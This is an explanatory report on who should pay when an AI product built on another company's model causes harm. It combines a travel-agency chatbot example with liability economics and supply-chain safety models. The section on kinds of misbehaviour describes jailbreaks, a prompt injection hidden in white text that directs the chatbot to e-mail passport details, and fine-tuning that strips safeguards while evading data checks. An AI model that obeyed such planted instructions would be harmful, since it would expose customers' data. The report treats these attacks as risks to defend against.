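# Who should pay when an AI product built on another company's model misbehaves

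## Two companies, one product: who controls what

Many AI products are made by two companies. The model provider trains a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it. Such a model generates text and can carry out tasks in response to written input. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are examples. The integrator builds software around the model and offers the result under its own name, perhaps as a shop's customer-service chatbot or a tool for drafting contracts. Integrators need far less capital than providers, and there are many of them. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models had more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 and more than 18,000 late that year, according to Williams, Schuett and Anderljung's *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025).

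Products of this kind sometimes misbehave, producing a harmful answer or taking a harmful action, either because someone provoked it or during ordinary use. The provider or the integrator can pay for the loss, and if neither does, the person harmed bears it. Who pays also affects prevention, because a company that expects to pay for failures has a reason to put money and effort into preventing them. This report calls that effort and spending, by either company, safety investment. How much it can achieve depends on what each company controls, and one ordinary request to a chatbot shows most of what that is.

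### One request, start to finish

A travel agency's chatbot may run on a hosted model, which stays on the provider's computers. In this example, a customer tells the chatbot she wants to cancel Friday's trip to Lisbon and get a refund.

The customer's message reaches the agency first. The agency's software can confirm that she has logged in, reject overlong messages and filter for abuse. It then builds the request for the model by combining her message with the agency's standing instructions (discuss travel only; never promise a refund above €300), her booking record and the page of cancellation terms. The request also lists the chatbot's tools, which are separate programs that the model can call. This chatbot has one for cancelling bookings and one for paying refunds.

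The bundle goes to the provider through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another's. The provider can add its own instructions and run classifiers, programs that score text for signs of forbidden use. The model then generates a reply. When instructions conflict, the model should follow a ranking that the provider taught it in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by rules that OpenAI can vary between products, the integrator's instructions, the user's instructions, and soft defaults. Retrieved documents and tool output have no authority by default, so the model should take facts from the cancellation page but ignore any command written there. An integrator can change defaults such as tone but cannot lift the fixed rules, according to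 OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI describes this behavior as a target and concedes that its models do not yet fully meet it.

To cancel the trip, the model outputs a short command with the name of the tool and the booking number. The agency's software executes the command, and the agency can program it to reject refunds above €300 whatever the model has written, or to hold them until an employee approves. The tool's result goes back to the model, which generates a confirmation. The provider can screen the confirmation before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks, and the user receives nothing if the checks fail. The agency can also filter the confirmation before it appears on the customer's screen.

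Both companies may have a record of the exchange afterwards. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include prompts and responses. The agency decides how long to keep its own copy, within the limits of privacy law.

### The controls on each side

The table lists the main controls. Most come from the providers' own accounts of their practices and advice to customers, in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) and *API Safeguards Tools*, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices*.

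| Point of control | Model provider | Integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests; tests it before release | Chooses the model; tests the finished product, including against people trying to break it |
| Instructions and data | Sets rules that no integrator can override | Writes the product's instructions; selects and updates its documents |
| Incoming messages | Runs classifiers; can add corrective instructions during a conversation | Runs its own filter; caps length, or offers menus in place of free text |
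| Answers | Delays or stops a reply | Filters replies; shows pre-approved text; sends risky replies to a human reviewer |
| Actions | Trains the model to take care with irreversible steps | Decides which tools exist, what limits they have and which actions need approval |
| Users | Blocks one user, if the integrator supplies an identifier; suspends the integrator | Requires log-in; checks age; warns or suspends users |
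| Records | Searches for patterns across sessions and accounts | Connects a conversation to a known customer and to what happened next |

Much of the right-hand column is optional. For example, OpenAI recommends that integrators attach a scrambled identifier for each user but does not require it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does impose some duties. A consumer-facing chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, and a qualified person must review individual advice or decisions in fields such as medicine, credit and insurance. The review requirement would apply to the travel agency if its chatbot began deciding travel-insurance claims, although Anthropic exempts decisions to pay a claim where the law allows.

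The provider's powers are blunter. If an integrator's traffic repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning e-mail. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. With a user identifier, it can block only the user responsible. But OpenAI currently describes these individual blocks as a response to suspicious biological or chemical activity, and a chatbot that invents refund terms would probably trigger none of these measures. Filters also cost money to run. Anthropic writes that its classifiers must process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) while limiting computing costs and interference with harmless conversations.

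Neither company sees the whole exchange. The agency knows its customer, its cancellation terms and whether the refund went through. It may not see the provider's inserted instructions or the model's reasoning before it answered, which OpenAI withholds partly for competitive reasons. The provider handles traffic from thousands of products and can notice the same attack on many of them, but it lacks context about each one. OpenAI notes that a model used over the API cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the integrator, and rarely has information about safeguards outside the model.

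Even this partial view depends on who keeps the logs. Many companies in regulated industries do not want a provider to store their customers' data, so OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers an arrangement called zero data retention. An integrator that accepts OpenAI's version becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. Under its own version, Anthropic stores no inputs or outputs except to meet legal duties or combat misuse, but it still keeps its classifiers' results. Without stored logs, a provider can check each message on its own but will miss sophisticated misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system to address this, in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans them, and any warnings go to the customer. A third company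 can also hold the logs. When an integrator uses a model through Amazon's cloud business, AWS, any retained text is stored by AWS and not shared with the model's maker, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

### When the integrator changes the model

So far the agency has used the model as it came, but integrators can also customise it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the ways of doing so from light to heavy. The lightest are writing prompts, adjusting a setting such as the randomness of the output, and supplying documents. Fine-tuning is heavier. The integrator trains the model further on its own examples, which usually changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, is the heaviest. Hacker and Holweg treat every output as a joint product of the two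 companies, with the integrator's share growing as it customises more.

Fine-tuning can undo the provider's safety work without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues cite experiments by Qi and colleagues in which training on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened models' safeguards. They also cite Halawi and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions, and whose method evaded inspection of the training data. An agency that trained its chatbot on old transcripts to make it friendlier might therefore also make it easier to abuse and never find out. OpenAI runs safety checks on the fine-tuned models it hosts, but it cannot foresee every change its customers will make.

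Control shifts much further to the integrator when a provider publishes its model's weights, as some do, including Meta with its Llama models. The integrator can then run the model on its own machines, so requests no longer pass through the provider, which can't filter them, log them or suspend anyone. The provider keeps only two of the controls in the table's left-hand column, training and testing before release, and others can remove the safety training fairly cheaply. However, an integrator that has the weights may be better equipped to find the risks it has introduced than one working over an API. It is hard to say how often modified models have hurt people. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases, possibly because it is difficult to prove that a modification caused the harm.

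### Four kinds of misbehaviour

Which company could have prevented a failure depends a good deal on what sort of failure it was.

A jailbreak is input that a user crafts to make a model produce what its makers meant it to refuse. Suppose a customer presents a request for help with forging a passport as a scene from a novel, and the chatbot supplies the method. The provider trains the model to refuse such requests, and because the same trick may work on other products built on that model, a fix by the provider can protect all of them. The agency could also have prevented this by limiting the chatbot to choosing among approved help articles. Other jailbreaks target the agency's own rules, as when a customer gets the chatbot to sell a €600 flight for €1. The provider never knew the right fare, and a price check in the agency's booking software would do more to prevent this than further model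 training. In both cases the user is also at fault, which matters if she is the one asking for compensation.

Instructions can also be hidden in outside text, an attack called prompt injection. For example, the chatbot opens a hotel's web page to look up breakfast times and finds instructions, in white letters on a white background, to e-mail the guest's passport details to a stranger. The customer did nothing unusual, and the attacker may be impossible to trace. OpenAI lists malicious instructions on websites among the risks its models should withstand, so better training is one remedy. The agency could also have limited the chatbot to trusted pages or not given it an e-mail tool, because an injected command can only make the chatbot use tools it already has.

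A chatbot can also give a false or harmful answer in ordinary use, without an attacker. Suppose the agency's chatbot tells the customer that the Lisbon trip is refundable when it is not. If the agency left last year's terms in the chatbot's data, the agency was the company that could have prevented the error. Hacker and Holweg describe a similar case in which outdated maintenance documents endanger factory workers. If the terms were current and the model misstated them, the error is more attributable to the provider, though the agency could still have shown the official page instead of a generated answer.

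Hacker and Holweg propose telling such cases apart by keeping an unmodified copy of the model and testing whether it produces the same fault. If the copy behaves well under standard conditions, they consider it reasonable to blame the integrator's changes to the model or use of it. The test helps, but passing it does not fully clear the provider. Outputs vary from run to run, and Hacker and Holweg note that a few redundant words in a prompt can degrade them. A weakness in the base model may also appear only with a particular set of documents and instructions.

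The last kind is a product unsuited to its audience. The agency starts selling school trips and directs twelve-year-olds to a chatbot meant for adult travellers, which recommends bars. Each answer might be fine for an adult. The integrator chose the audience, and Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says integrators are "best positioned to address risks specific to your deployment". Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it is sound where age is concerned, because the provider receives text, while the agency can check how old its customers are. The provider still has a role. Anthropic requires extra safeguards from products that let minors use its models directly, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the company revised its Model Spec in August 2026 partly to clarify how its models should deal with teenagers.

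### Who pays

Control over a failure is separate from the duty to pay for it. In its published guidance for Claude, Anthropic calls itself "ultimately responsible for Claude" and says integrators "take on responsibility" for appropriate use on their platforms. Neither phrase settles who owes a customer money. Answering that question requires four legal terms.

Suppose the customer cancels because of the chatbot's false answer and loses €900. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it caused however careful it was, so the agency would have to pay even if it proved that it had tested the chatbot for months. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care, for instance by leaving old terms in the data. Where the law holds both companies responsible, joint and several liability lets the customer claim the whole €900 from either one, and the company that pays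 can usually try to recover a share from the other. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from claims. If the provider has given the agency one that covers this case, the agency pays the customer and the provider reimburses the agency.

How the €900 is divided affects how much the two companies together invest in safety. If the agency bears all of it, the agency has a strong reason to update its cancellation page and cap its refunds, while the provider's main reason to improve the model is the fear of losing customers. If the provider bears all of it, the pressure falls on a company that cannot know whether the page is out of date. Splitting the sum gives each company a weaker reason to act, and each may hope that the other will do the work. The division that produces the most investment may not be the best one. An agency could prevent every false answer by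 switching the chatbot off, but Anthropic counts excessive caution as a real downside.

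## What the economics of accidents predicts

Since the 1960s, economists have studied how to divide accident losses, mostly those from cars, smoke and dangerous products. They usually judge outcomes by total cost, which is everyone's spending on precautions plus the average losses that still occur. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, Shavell (2005) writes this for a single injurer as *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm. The best level of care minimizes this sum and usually leaves some risk.

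The travel agency's chatbot can serve as an example, with invented figures. Suppose a prompt injection could make the chatbot e-mail thousands of customers' passport details to a stranger, doing $10 million of harm. The chance of this is 1% a year, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The provider could train its model further to resist such attacks, at $22,000 a year. The agency could have an employee approve outgoing e-mails, at $12,000 a year. Either precaution makes a leak less likely but no smaller. In thousands of dollars a year, the possible outcomes are:

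| Who takes precautions | Safety spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Integrator only | 12 | 65 | 77 |
| Provider only | 22 | 60 | 82 |
| Both | 34 | 30 | 64 |

The total of safety spending and expected loss is lowest when both companies invest, but more spending does not always reduce it. If only one company acts, the provider's training prevents more harm than the agency's approval step, but the approval step leaves a lower total because it is much cheaper. Suppose the agency could also pay staff to check the chatbot's work around the clock, which would cost 40 and remove a further 25 of expected loss. The chatbot would be safest with all three measures, but the total would rise from 64 to 79.

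### If the two companies could bargain

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm is "a problem of a reciprocal nature". Protecting a factory's neighbours from its smoke harms the factory, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. Most earlier economists thought the factory should pay for the damage. Coase argued that if the two sides can bargain freely, they will find the cheaper solution themselves, whichever side the law favours.

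The agency and the provider could do the same. If the law makes the agency pay for every leak, the agency adds the approval step and still expects to lose 65. Further training by the provider would save it another 35, so it will pay up to 35 more for a better-trained model, and the provider will accept anything above 22. If the law makes the provider pay instead, the approval step would save the provider 30, so it can offer the agency a discount of between 12 and 30 for adding one. Both companies invest under either law and their combined cost is 64, so the law affects only how that cost is divided between them.

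This result became famous as the Coase theorem, though Coase did not mean to propose one. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) describes the negotiated solutions in Coase's article as little more than a convenient fiction, which he used to expose the flaws in the older theory.

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) shows that market prices can achieve the same result as bargaining. It models a competitive market for a dangerous product, such as a gun, whose users sometimes injure other people. Buyers in the model can see how safe each version is. If users can afford to pay for all the harm they do, the best rule makes them alone liable. They then handle the product carefully, pay extra for every safety feature worth its cost, and buy no more of the product than they should. The manufacturer owes the victims nothing but still builds a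 safe product because its customers demand one. With the provider as manufacturer and the agency as user, the total would again be 64.

But the agency would have to know what it was buying, and it cannot inspect a model's training. The provider, in turn, cannot tell whether the agency's employee reads the e-mails before clicking "approve". Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, expect bargaining to fail along AI supply chains because the companies have different information, striking deals is costly, and some victims have no contract with any of the companies. The rest of the example therefore assumes that neither company can make a contract depend on the other's care.

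### One company pays, or both share

If the agency alone is strictly liable, it invests in the approval step, which costs 12 and saves it 35. The provider owes nothing, so it does nothing, and the total cost is 77. If the provider alone is strictly liable, it spends 22 on training to save 40, the agency drops its approval step, and the total cost is 82. Provider liability is the worse rule because its total cost is 5 higher, even though it leads to nearly twice the safety spending and fewer leaks.

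The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party who can prevent an accident most cheaply the "least-cost avoider." Li and colleagues note that in 2019 an expert group on new technologies recommended that the European Union put losses on this party or on the one that can insure most cheaply. But Shavell points out that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident entirely on its own, which would make a second precaution a waste. Some chatbot failures fit this assumption, such as the flight sold for €1, which a fare check alone would stop. The passport leak doesn't, because the provider's training is still worth more than it costs after the agency has added its approval step.

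If each company pays half of the losses, the agency invests alone and the total is 77, the same as if the agency paid for everything. The provider would save only half of the losses its training prevents, which is 17.5 if the agency has an approval step and 20 if it does not. The training costs 22, so the provider does not invest in it. The agency also saves only half, but that half is 17.5 and its approval step costs 12, so it still invests.

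No other split does better. The provider will invest alongside the agency only if it bears at least 22/35 of the loss, or 63%, and the agency will invest alongside the provider only if it bears at least 12/30, or 40%. These shares add up to 103%, so no split can get both to invest. If the provider's share is below 60%, only the agency invests, and if it is above 63%, only the provider does. Between 60% and 63%, each company would invest if it thought the other would not, but would prefer that the other invest. This is free-riding, spending less on safety in the hope that another party will make up the difference.

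*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed the same difficulty among people who work together and share what they earn. With accidents, each company should spend on care until its last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. A company that bears a share *s* of the loss saves only *s* dollars from that last dollar, so it stops too early. Both companies would stop at the right point only if each bore the whole loss, but their shares, *s* and 1 − *s*, add up to 1.

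More elaborate formulas for sharing the loss do not help. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's theorem, proves this for every sharing rule, including ones with sudden jumps. Suppose one company spends a dollar less on care and the expected loss rises by a dollar. To deter this, the rule must charge that company at least a dollar more. But nobody can see which company cut back, so the rule must charge each of them a dollar more. That requires collecting two dollars for each extra dollar of loss, and a rule that only divides the loss can collect only one.

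The theorem applies to care that companies can adjust in small steps. With all-or-nothing precautions like the two in the example, a split can get both companies to invest if the shares they each need to bear add up to no more than 100%. If the provider's training cost 20 instead of 22, the provider would need to bear only 57%, and a split of 58 to 42 would work. But to find that split, a court or legislature would need to know what each precaution costs and how much it prevents. Holmström's result also assumes that the parties do not mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that if team members are risk-averse, a contract that punishes all but one of them after a bad result can sometimes produce the best effort without money leaving the team. A court seems unlikely to divide damages that way.

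### Making each company face the whole loss

Negligence avoids the problem because it does not divide the loss in advance. Suppose due care means the training for the provider and the approval step for the agency. A company that takes due care pays nothing for the loss, and if only one company is careless, it pays the whole loss. If the agency is careful, the provider can spend 22 or expect to pay 65. If the provider is careful, the agency can spend 12 or expect to pay 60. Both therefore invest, and the total is 64. Joint carelessness is not stable, because at least one company would always do better by taking its precaution and leaving the other to pay. Shavell writes in his survey that this makes negligence superior to strict liability when two injurers act independently, a result he credits to Landes and Posner.

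The customers bear the remaining 30. The rule also requires a great deal of the courts. Under strict liability a court needs to know only how much harm occurred, but under negligence it must also work out how much care was right and how much each company took. The standard can't include precautions the court cannot observe, so the companies have no reason to take them. A court could probably check whether the agency had an approval step, but it would find it much harder to decide how much training against hidden instructions is reasonable.

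If the court sets the standard too low, the companies will do only what it requires. If it sets the standard somewhat too high, they will usually comply and the extra money is wasted. Suppose the court wrongly expects the provider to spend 25 on tests that prevent nothing, on top of 22 on useful training. Complying costs the provider 47. Refusing costs it 52, made up of the 22 for training and 30 in expected damages. So it complies, and the total rises to 89. Shavell finds that companies also tend to take too much care when they cannot predict how a court will judge them, because the extra spending protects them against a mistaken verdict.

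A fine can also make each company face the whole loss. After a leak, one company pays the victims $10 million and the other pays the state $10 million. The training now costs the provider 22 and saves it at least 35, and the approval step costs the agency 12 and saves it at least 30, so both invest. The fine only transfers money, so the total cost is still 64. Holmström's solution for teams has the same structure, in that an outsider runs a scheme whose payments do not add up to what the team earns.

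Fines also have drawbacks. The companies would pay twice the harm they cause, and the chatbot's price would have to cover it, so some customers would give up a service that is worth more to them than its true cost. After a leak, the companies could also gain $10 million by settling with the victims before the state heard about it. And if the two companies can bargain after all, they will treat each dollar of harm as costing them two, so they would hire the round-the-clock staff, spending 40 to avoid 50 in payments even though the staff would prevent only 25 in harm.

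Under a third rule, the court judges only one of the companies. In his survey, Shavell shows that when the victim of an accident could also have been more careful, both sides take the right amount of care if the injurer must pay unless the victim was negligent. With the agency in the victim's place, the provider pays for every leak unless the agency was careless, in which case the agency pays. The agency spends 12 to avoid paying an expected 60. Knowing this, the provider spends 22 to cut its expected payments from 65 to 30. The total cost is 64, the victims receive compensation, and no court has to evaluate how the provider trained its model. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose this type of rule for robots, with the manufacturer paying when neither the operator nor the victim was negligent. The same defence could apply against a customer who provoked the failure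 with a jailbreak.

### When the integrator cannot pay

In the example so far, both companies could pay $10 million, but many integrators could not. Suppose the agency has assets of $1.5 million and would go bankrupt after a leak. It is then judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. It therefore has too little reason to prevent that harm.

If the agency alone is liable, a 1% chance of losing $1.5 million gives it an expected cost of $15,000. The approval step would reduce that to $9,750, but the step costs $12,000 and saves the agency only $5,250, so the agency skips it. The provider owes nothing and takes no precautions either, so the total expected cost is $100,000. A rich agency facing the same liability would have added the step, reducing the total to $77,000.

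Hay and Spier propose residual liability, under which the user pays as much as it can and the manufacturer pays the rest. After a leak, the agency would lose its $1.5 million and the provider would pay $8.5 million. The training would then save the provider 85% of 40, or 34, so the provider would invest in it. The agency still would not add the approval step, and the total would be 82. No strict liability rule can take more than $1.5 million from the agency, so none can make it add that step, and 82 is the best total such a rule can achieve.

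Hay and Spier prove that residual liability is the best form of strict liability when all users are alike and cannot pay in full. The manufacturer's price covers its own expected payments, and the user bears the rest directly, so together they face the whole loss. The manufacturer therefore takes the whole loss into account when designing the product, and users buy the right amount of it. Users still take too little care, but holding them liable up to the value of their assets encourages them to take more. In the example, the agency would need assets of $4 million before it would invest alongside the provider. Under ordinary negligence, $2 million would be enough, because a careful agency would not be liable at all.

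Residual liability can do harm when some users are riskier than others. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. 99% of buyers are harmless and value it at $12.99, while the other 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm, it must charge at least $13, so the harmless buyers leave. The price then rises to $310, which only the harmful buyers will pay. A model provider that charged all integrators for the average risk could lose its safest customers in the same way. But this happens only if the seller can't tell its buyers apart, and a provider that hosts its model may know enough about each account to charge riskier integrators more.

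Residual liability can also make products too safe. If buyers know whether they could pay for an accident but sellers do not, solvent buyers choose a version with more safety features than are worth paying for. They do this to avoid the price that sellers charge to cover accidents that insolvent buyers can't pay for. Hay and Spier conclude that residual liability is better than making users alone pay, but only if enough users are insolvent. They leave open how far up the supply chain it should reach, such as whether the suppliers of the fertiliser, diesel fuel and rented truck used in the Oklahoma City bombing should all pay. For an AI product, the same question arises about the cloud company that hosts the model.

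A provider that must cover an integrator's shortfall has a reason to supervise it. Shavell gives the example of a large contractor that is liable for its small subcontractor's accidents and so insists on a particular safety device. Hay and Spier thought that manufacturers had little such power, because they lose control of a product once they sell it. A provider that hosts its model keeps some control, because it can cut off an integrator. If it could also check that the approval step was in use, it would pay the agency 12 to save itself 25.5, and the total would fall to 64.

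Other remedies act on the integrator directly. The law could require it to buy insurance, which it would be unlikely to buy voluntarily, because a full policy at a fair price costs 100 a year and without one the agency expects to lose only 15. If the insurer can see whether there is an approval step, it will offer a premium of 65 to an agency that has one, and the agency will add it. If the insurer cannot see this, the premium will be the same either way and the agency will not add the step. Shavell also considers a yearly tax equal to the expected harm. A company with $1.5 million could afford 100 a year but not $10 million at once, though the state would have to know the risk in advance to set the tax. The state could also order the precaution as a minimum safety standard, but regulators often know less than companies do about what a precaution costs and achieves.

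### Harms that nobody traces

Liability deters a company only if someone notices the harm, connects it to that company and sues. Suppose half of all leaks go unnoticed or can't be linked to the chatbot. If the agency is liable and can pay, the approval step saves it 17.5 instead of 35, still more than the step's cost of 12. If the provider alone is liable, the training saves it 20 instead of 40, less than the training's cost of 22. The provider therefore skips the training, and the total cost of leaks and precautions rises from 82 to 100.

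The textbook correction is to raise damages. If victims succeed in only one case out of two, each award should be twice the harm, so that the company pays for the full harm on average. This works only if the court can estimate how many cases it never sees. If its estimate is too high, companies will spend too much on care and offer too little of the product.

When the cause of a harm is uncertain, courts traditionally make a defendant pay if it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose customers' details turn up for sale, and there is a 40% chance that the chatbot leaked them and a 60% chance that someone stole them from a hotel. Under the traditional test, neither AI company pays. If such cases are common and the chatbot is usually the less likely cause, neither company has a reason to prevent leaks. Shavell describes an alternative in which a defendant pays in proportion to the likelihood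 that it caused the harm, here 40%. This restores the right incentives if the court estimates the percentages correctly.

Small losses cause a different problem. The customer who loses €900 because of a false answer about refunds will not sue if suing would cost her €2,000. Her lawsuit might still have been worthwhile for society, since the threat of such lawsuits could have made the agency correct its data, but no individual customer has a reason to count that benefit when deciding whether to sue.

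Lawsuits also cost money. Strict liability on a solvent agency lowers the total by 23, from 100 to 77, and the agency pays victims an expected 65 a year. Legal costs above about 35 cents per dollar paid to victims would therefore cancel that gain. Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system costs, on average, a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. A single $10 million claim may well cost proportionally less than the average car accident claim, but it would have to cost much less for any of the gain to remain. Negligence should produce fewer lawsuits, since careful companies owe nothing, but each dispute is likely to cost more because the court must examine how careful the companies were.

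### What prices and contracts can undo

The agency and the provider cannot make a contract depend on each other's care, but both will know about a $10 million claim, and they can agree in advance who will pay it. Suppose the law puts the whole loss on the provider, which gives a total of 82. The provider could ask the agency for an indemnity and lower its price in return. The agency would then have a reason to add its approval step, and the provider would drop its training. The total would fall to 77, leaving the companies 5 to divide.

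If they are both solvent and agreements cost little to reach, they can get to 77 in this way from any legal split. They cannot get any lower, because an indemnity only divides the same loss again, so Holmström's problem still applies. The legal split would then affect the price of access to the model more than it affects safety. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, excludes such agreements from his model on the grounds that bargaining and recording them costs too much. That is plausible for drivers and pedestrians, but a provider and its integrators have already signed a contract.

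Agreements between the companies will not help when the agency has only $1.5 million and is solely liable. The expected loss is then 15 a year for the two companies together and 85 for the customers. The companies have no reason to fix this, because most of the loss falls on the customers, who have no part in the deal.

The customers could still protect themselves by buying elsewhere, if they knew enough. In his 1980 article, Shavell considers restaurants that might give their customers food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, every restaurant will take proper care even if it is never liable, because diners will avoid the dangerous ones or demand a lower price. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that improves its kitchen cannot charge more for it, so without liability none will, although diners will eat out less often because of the risk. If diners underestimate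 the average risk, they will also eat out too much.

A traveller choosing between two agencies can't compare the risk that their chatbots will leak her passport details, and she may not know the risk exists. A negligence rule could still get both companies behind a chatbot to take precautions, but its price would then cover only the 34 they spend on them, not the 30 that customers still lose to leaks. People who underestimated the risk would use the chatbot too much. When the companies must also pay for the leaks that no reasonable precaution prevents, the price covers the full 64, and customers make the right choice without knowing anything about the risk.

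## Formal models of software and AI supply chains

In the travel-agency example, the provider and the agency chose their precautions at the same time. In practice the provider trains its model first and sells it to many integrators, each of which then decides what to add. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this sequence as a game, defined by a list of players, the order in which they move and a formula for what each one earns. They solve the game by starting from the last move and working backwards, since an early mover can predict how the others will respond.

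Besides liability, the games cover safety floors, which are minimum levels of safety that a regulator requires in advance, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Liability and safety floors can affect the same companies quite differently, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

### Software users who do not patch

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) presents an early game of this kind, with one vendor and many users. The vendor sets a price and, in the longer run, can also invest in code with fewer flaws. Users decide whether to buy the software and, when the vendor releases a patch (an update that closes a known flaw), whether to spend the time and money to install it. Users who skip the patch also endanger others, because attacks spread between unpatched machines.

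In simplified form, a user installs the patch if *c* < (1 − *s*)*pL*, where *c* is the cost of patching, *p* is the chance that an attack hits an unpatched machine, *L* is the loss from an attack, and *s* is the share of that loss the vendor must repay. Suppose patching costs €40 and the expected loss, *pL*, is €100. A user who bears the whole loss will patch. If the vendor must repay 70% of it, the user's expected loss falls to €30, and the user won't patch.

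August and Tunca find that vendor liability for losses does not improve welfare in the short run. Once the vendor can invest in better code, this liability can raise both investment and welfare, but only if "zero-day" attacks, which come before any patch exists, are rare enough. Making the vendor pay users' patching costs lowers *c* and leaves users with a reason to protect themselves. If zero-day attacks are fairly common and patching is cheap, making the vendor pay part of these costs is the best of the policies they compare. If zero-day attacks are rare enough, a government standard for the vendor's security investment can do better than either form of liability.

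These results depend on users having work to do after the sale. Patching matters less for hosted AI models, because the provider can install a fix for every integrator at once. Integrators still have similar work, such as replacing last year's cancellation terms, and they have less reason to do it if they expect compensation for every bad answer. However, August and Tunca's game includes only a vendor and its users, not an integrator.

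### A weak floor can make a product less safe

In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) add a second company, an integrator, to the supply chain. Before either company invests, a regulator announces minimum safety levels for the model as it leaves the provider, for the finished product, or for both. The provider then develops a model to some level of performance and safety, and the integrator can raise either or both for its own field, such as medicine or law. The two companies split the revenue from the finished product in fixed proportions. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

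This game includes no victims and no compensation payments. Companies earn money from safety only because customers value it. The findings concern minimum safety requirements, and Laufer and colleagues write that their game should not guide a choice between taxes and product liability.

The mechanism is easiest to follow without performance, in a version that Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) worked through in a first draft of the same title. Let *g* be the level of safety the provider reaches, *t* the total after the integrator has added its work, and *δ* the provider's share of revenue. With the simplest values for costs and prices, the two companies earn:

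- Provider: *δt* − *g*²
- Integrator: (1 − *δ*)*t* − (*t* − *g*)²

Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. Each company's cost is the square of its effort, so each further unit of effort costs more than the last. If the companies split revenue equally, the provider stops at 0.25, because further effort would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. The integrator then adds 0.25 for the same reason, regardless of where the provider stopped, which brings total safety to 0.50.

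Now the regulator requires a total of 0.49 from the finished product, which the product already exceeds. The provider can now do nothing, because the integrator has to reach 0.49 to sell anything. Doing so alone costs the integrator 0.240 out of revenue of 0.245, and the remaining profit of 0.005 is still better than leaving the market. The provider's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245. Since the provider has cut its effort by 0.25 and the integrator has added only 0.24, the product is less safe than it was without the rule, a result Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

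The table applies their formulas to several floors, with revenue always split equally.

| Floor | Provider's effort | Integrator's effort | Total safety | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 on the product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 on the product | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.40 on the provider | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
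| 0.50 on the provider, 1.00 on the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this version, every product floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. Lower floors change nothing, because the provider would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. A floor above 0.50 raises safety, since the product must now be safer than it was, but the provider still leaves nearly all the work to the integrator and takes nearly all the profit. A floor on the provider alone can't lower safety, because the provider must meet it and the integrator still adds its usual 0.25.

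The last row is the most surprising, because two rules that restrict the companies make both of them richer. Without floors, sharing the revenue makes both stop early, as sharing losses did in the previous section. Both would earn more if each did twice as much, but the provider could not rely on a promise to do so, because the integrator moves last and would gain by breaking it. Floors on both companies make the promise credible. The 2025 draft suggests this may help explain why some AI companies have asked for regulation.

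In the 2026 paper, companies can again invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved one example of this fuller game for 105,651 combinations of the two floors. Some weak floors lowered safety, some combinations raised both companies' profits, and some strict ones drove the companies out of the market. All of these combinations come from a single imaginary market, so their large number is not evidence that backfiring is common in real ones. Laufer and colleagues also proved a more general result: in every game with this type of cost formula, some floor will backfire, provided the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation.

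They also checked whether the companies could avoid the problem by negotiating the revenue split once they knew the floors. Across 49,686 further games and three standard theories of bargaining, backfiring still occurred, but only over a narrow range of floors and with a modest loss of safety. A wider range of floors benefited both companies.

One important assumption is that the provider's work counts towards the integrator's obligation. If the regulator instead required a fixed amount of work from the integrator, such as a set programme of tests, the integrator would not have to fill gaps left by the provider, so the provider would gain nothing by leaving them. Another important assumption is that the integrator can only add safety, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) acknowledged in the conference version of the paper. A floor on the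 provider alone looks less reliable if the integrator can undo the provider's work.

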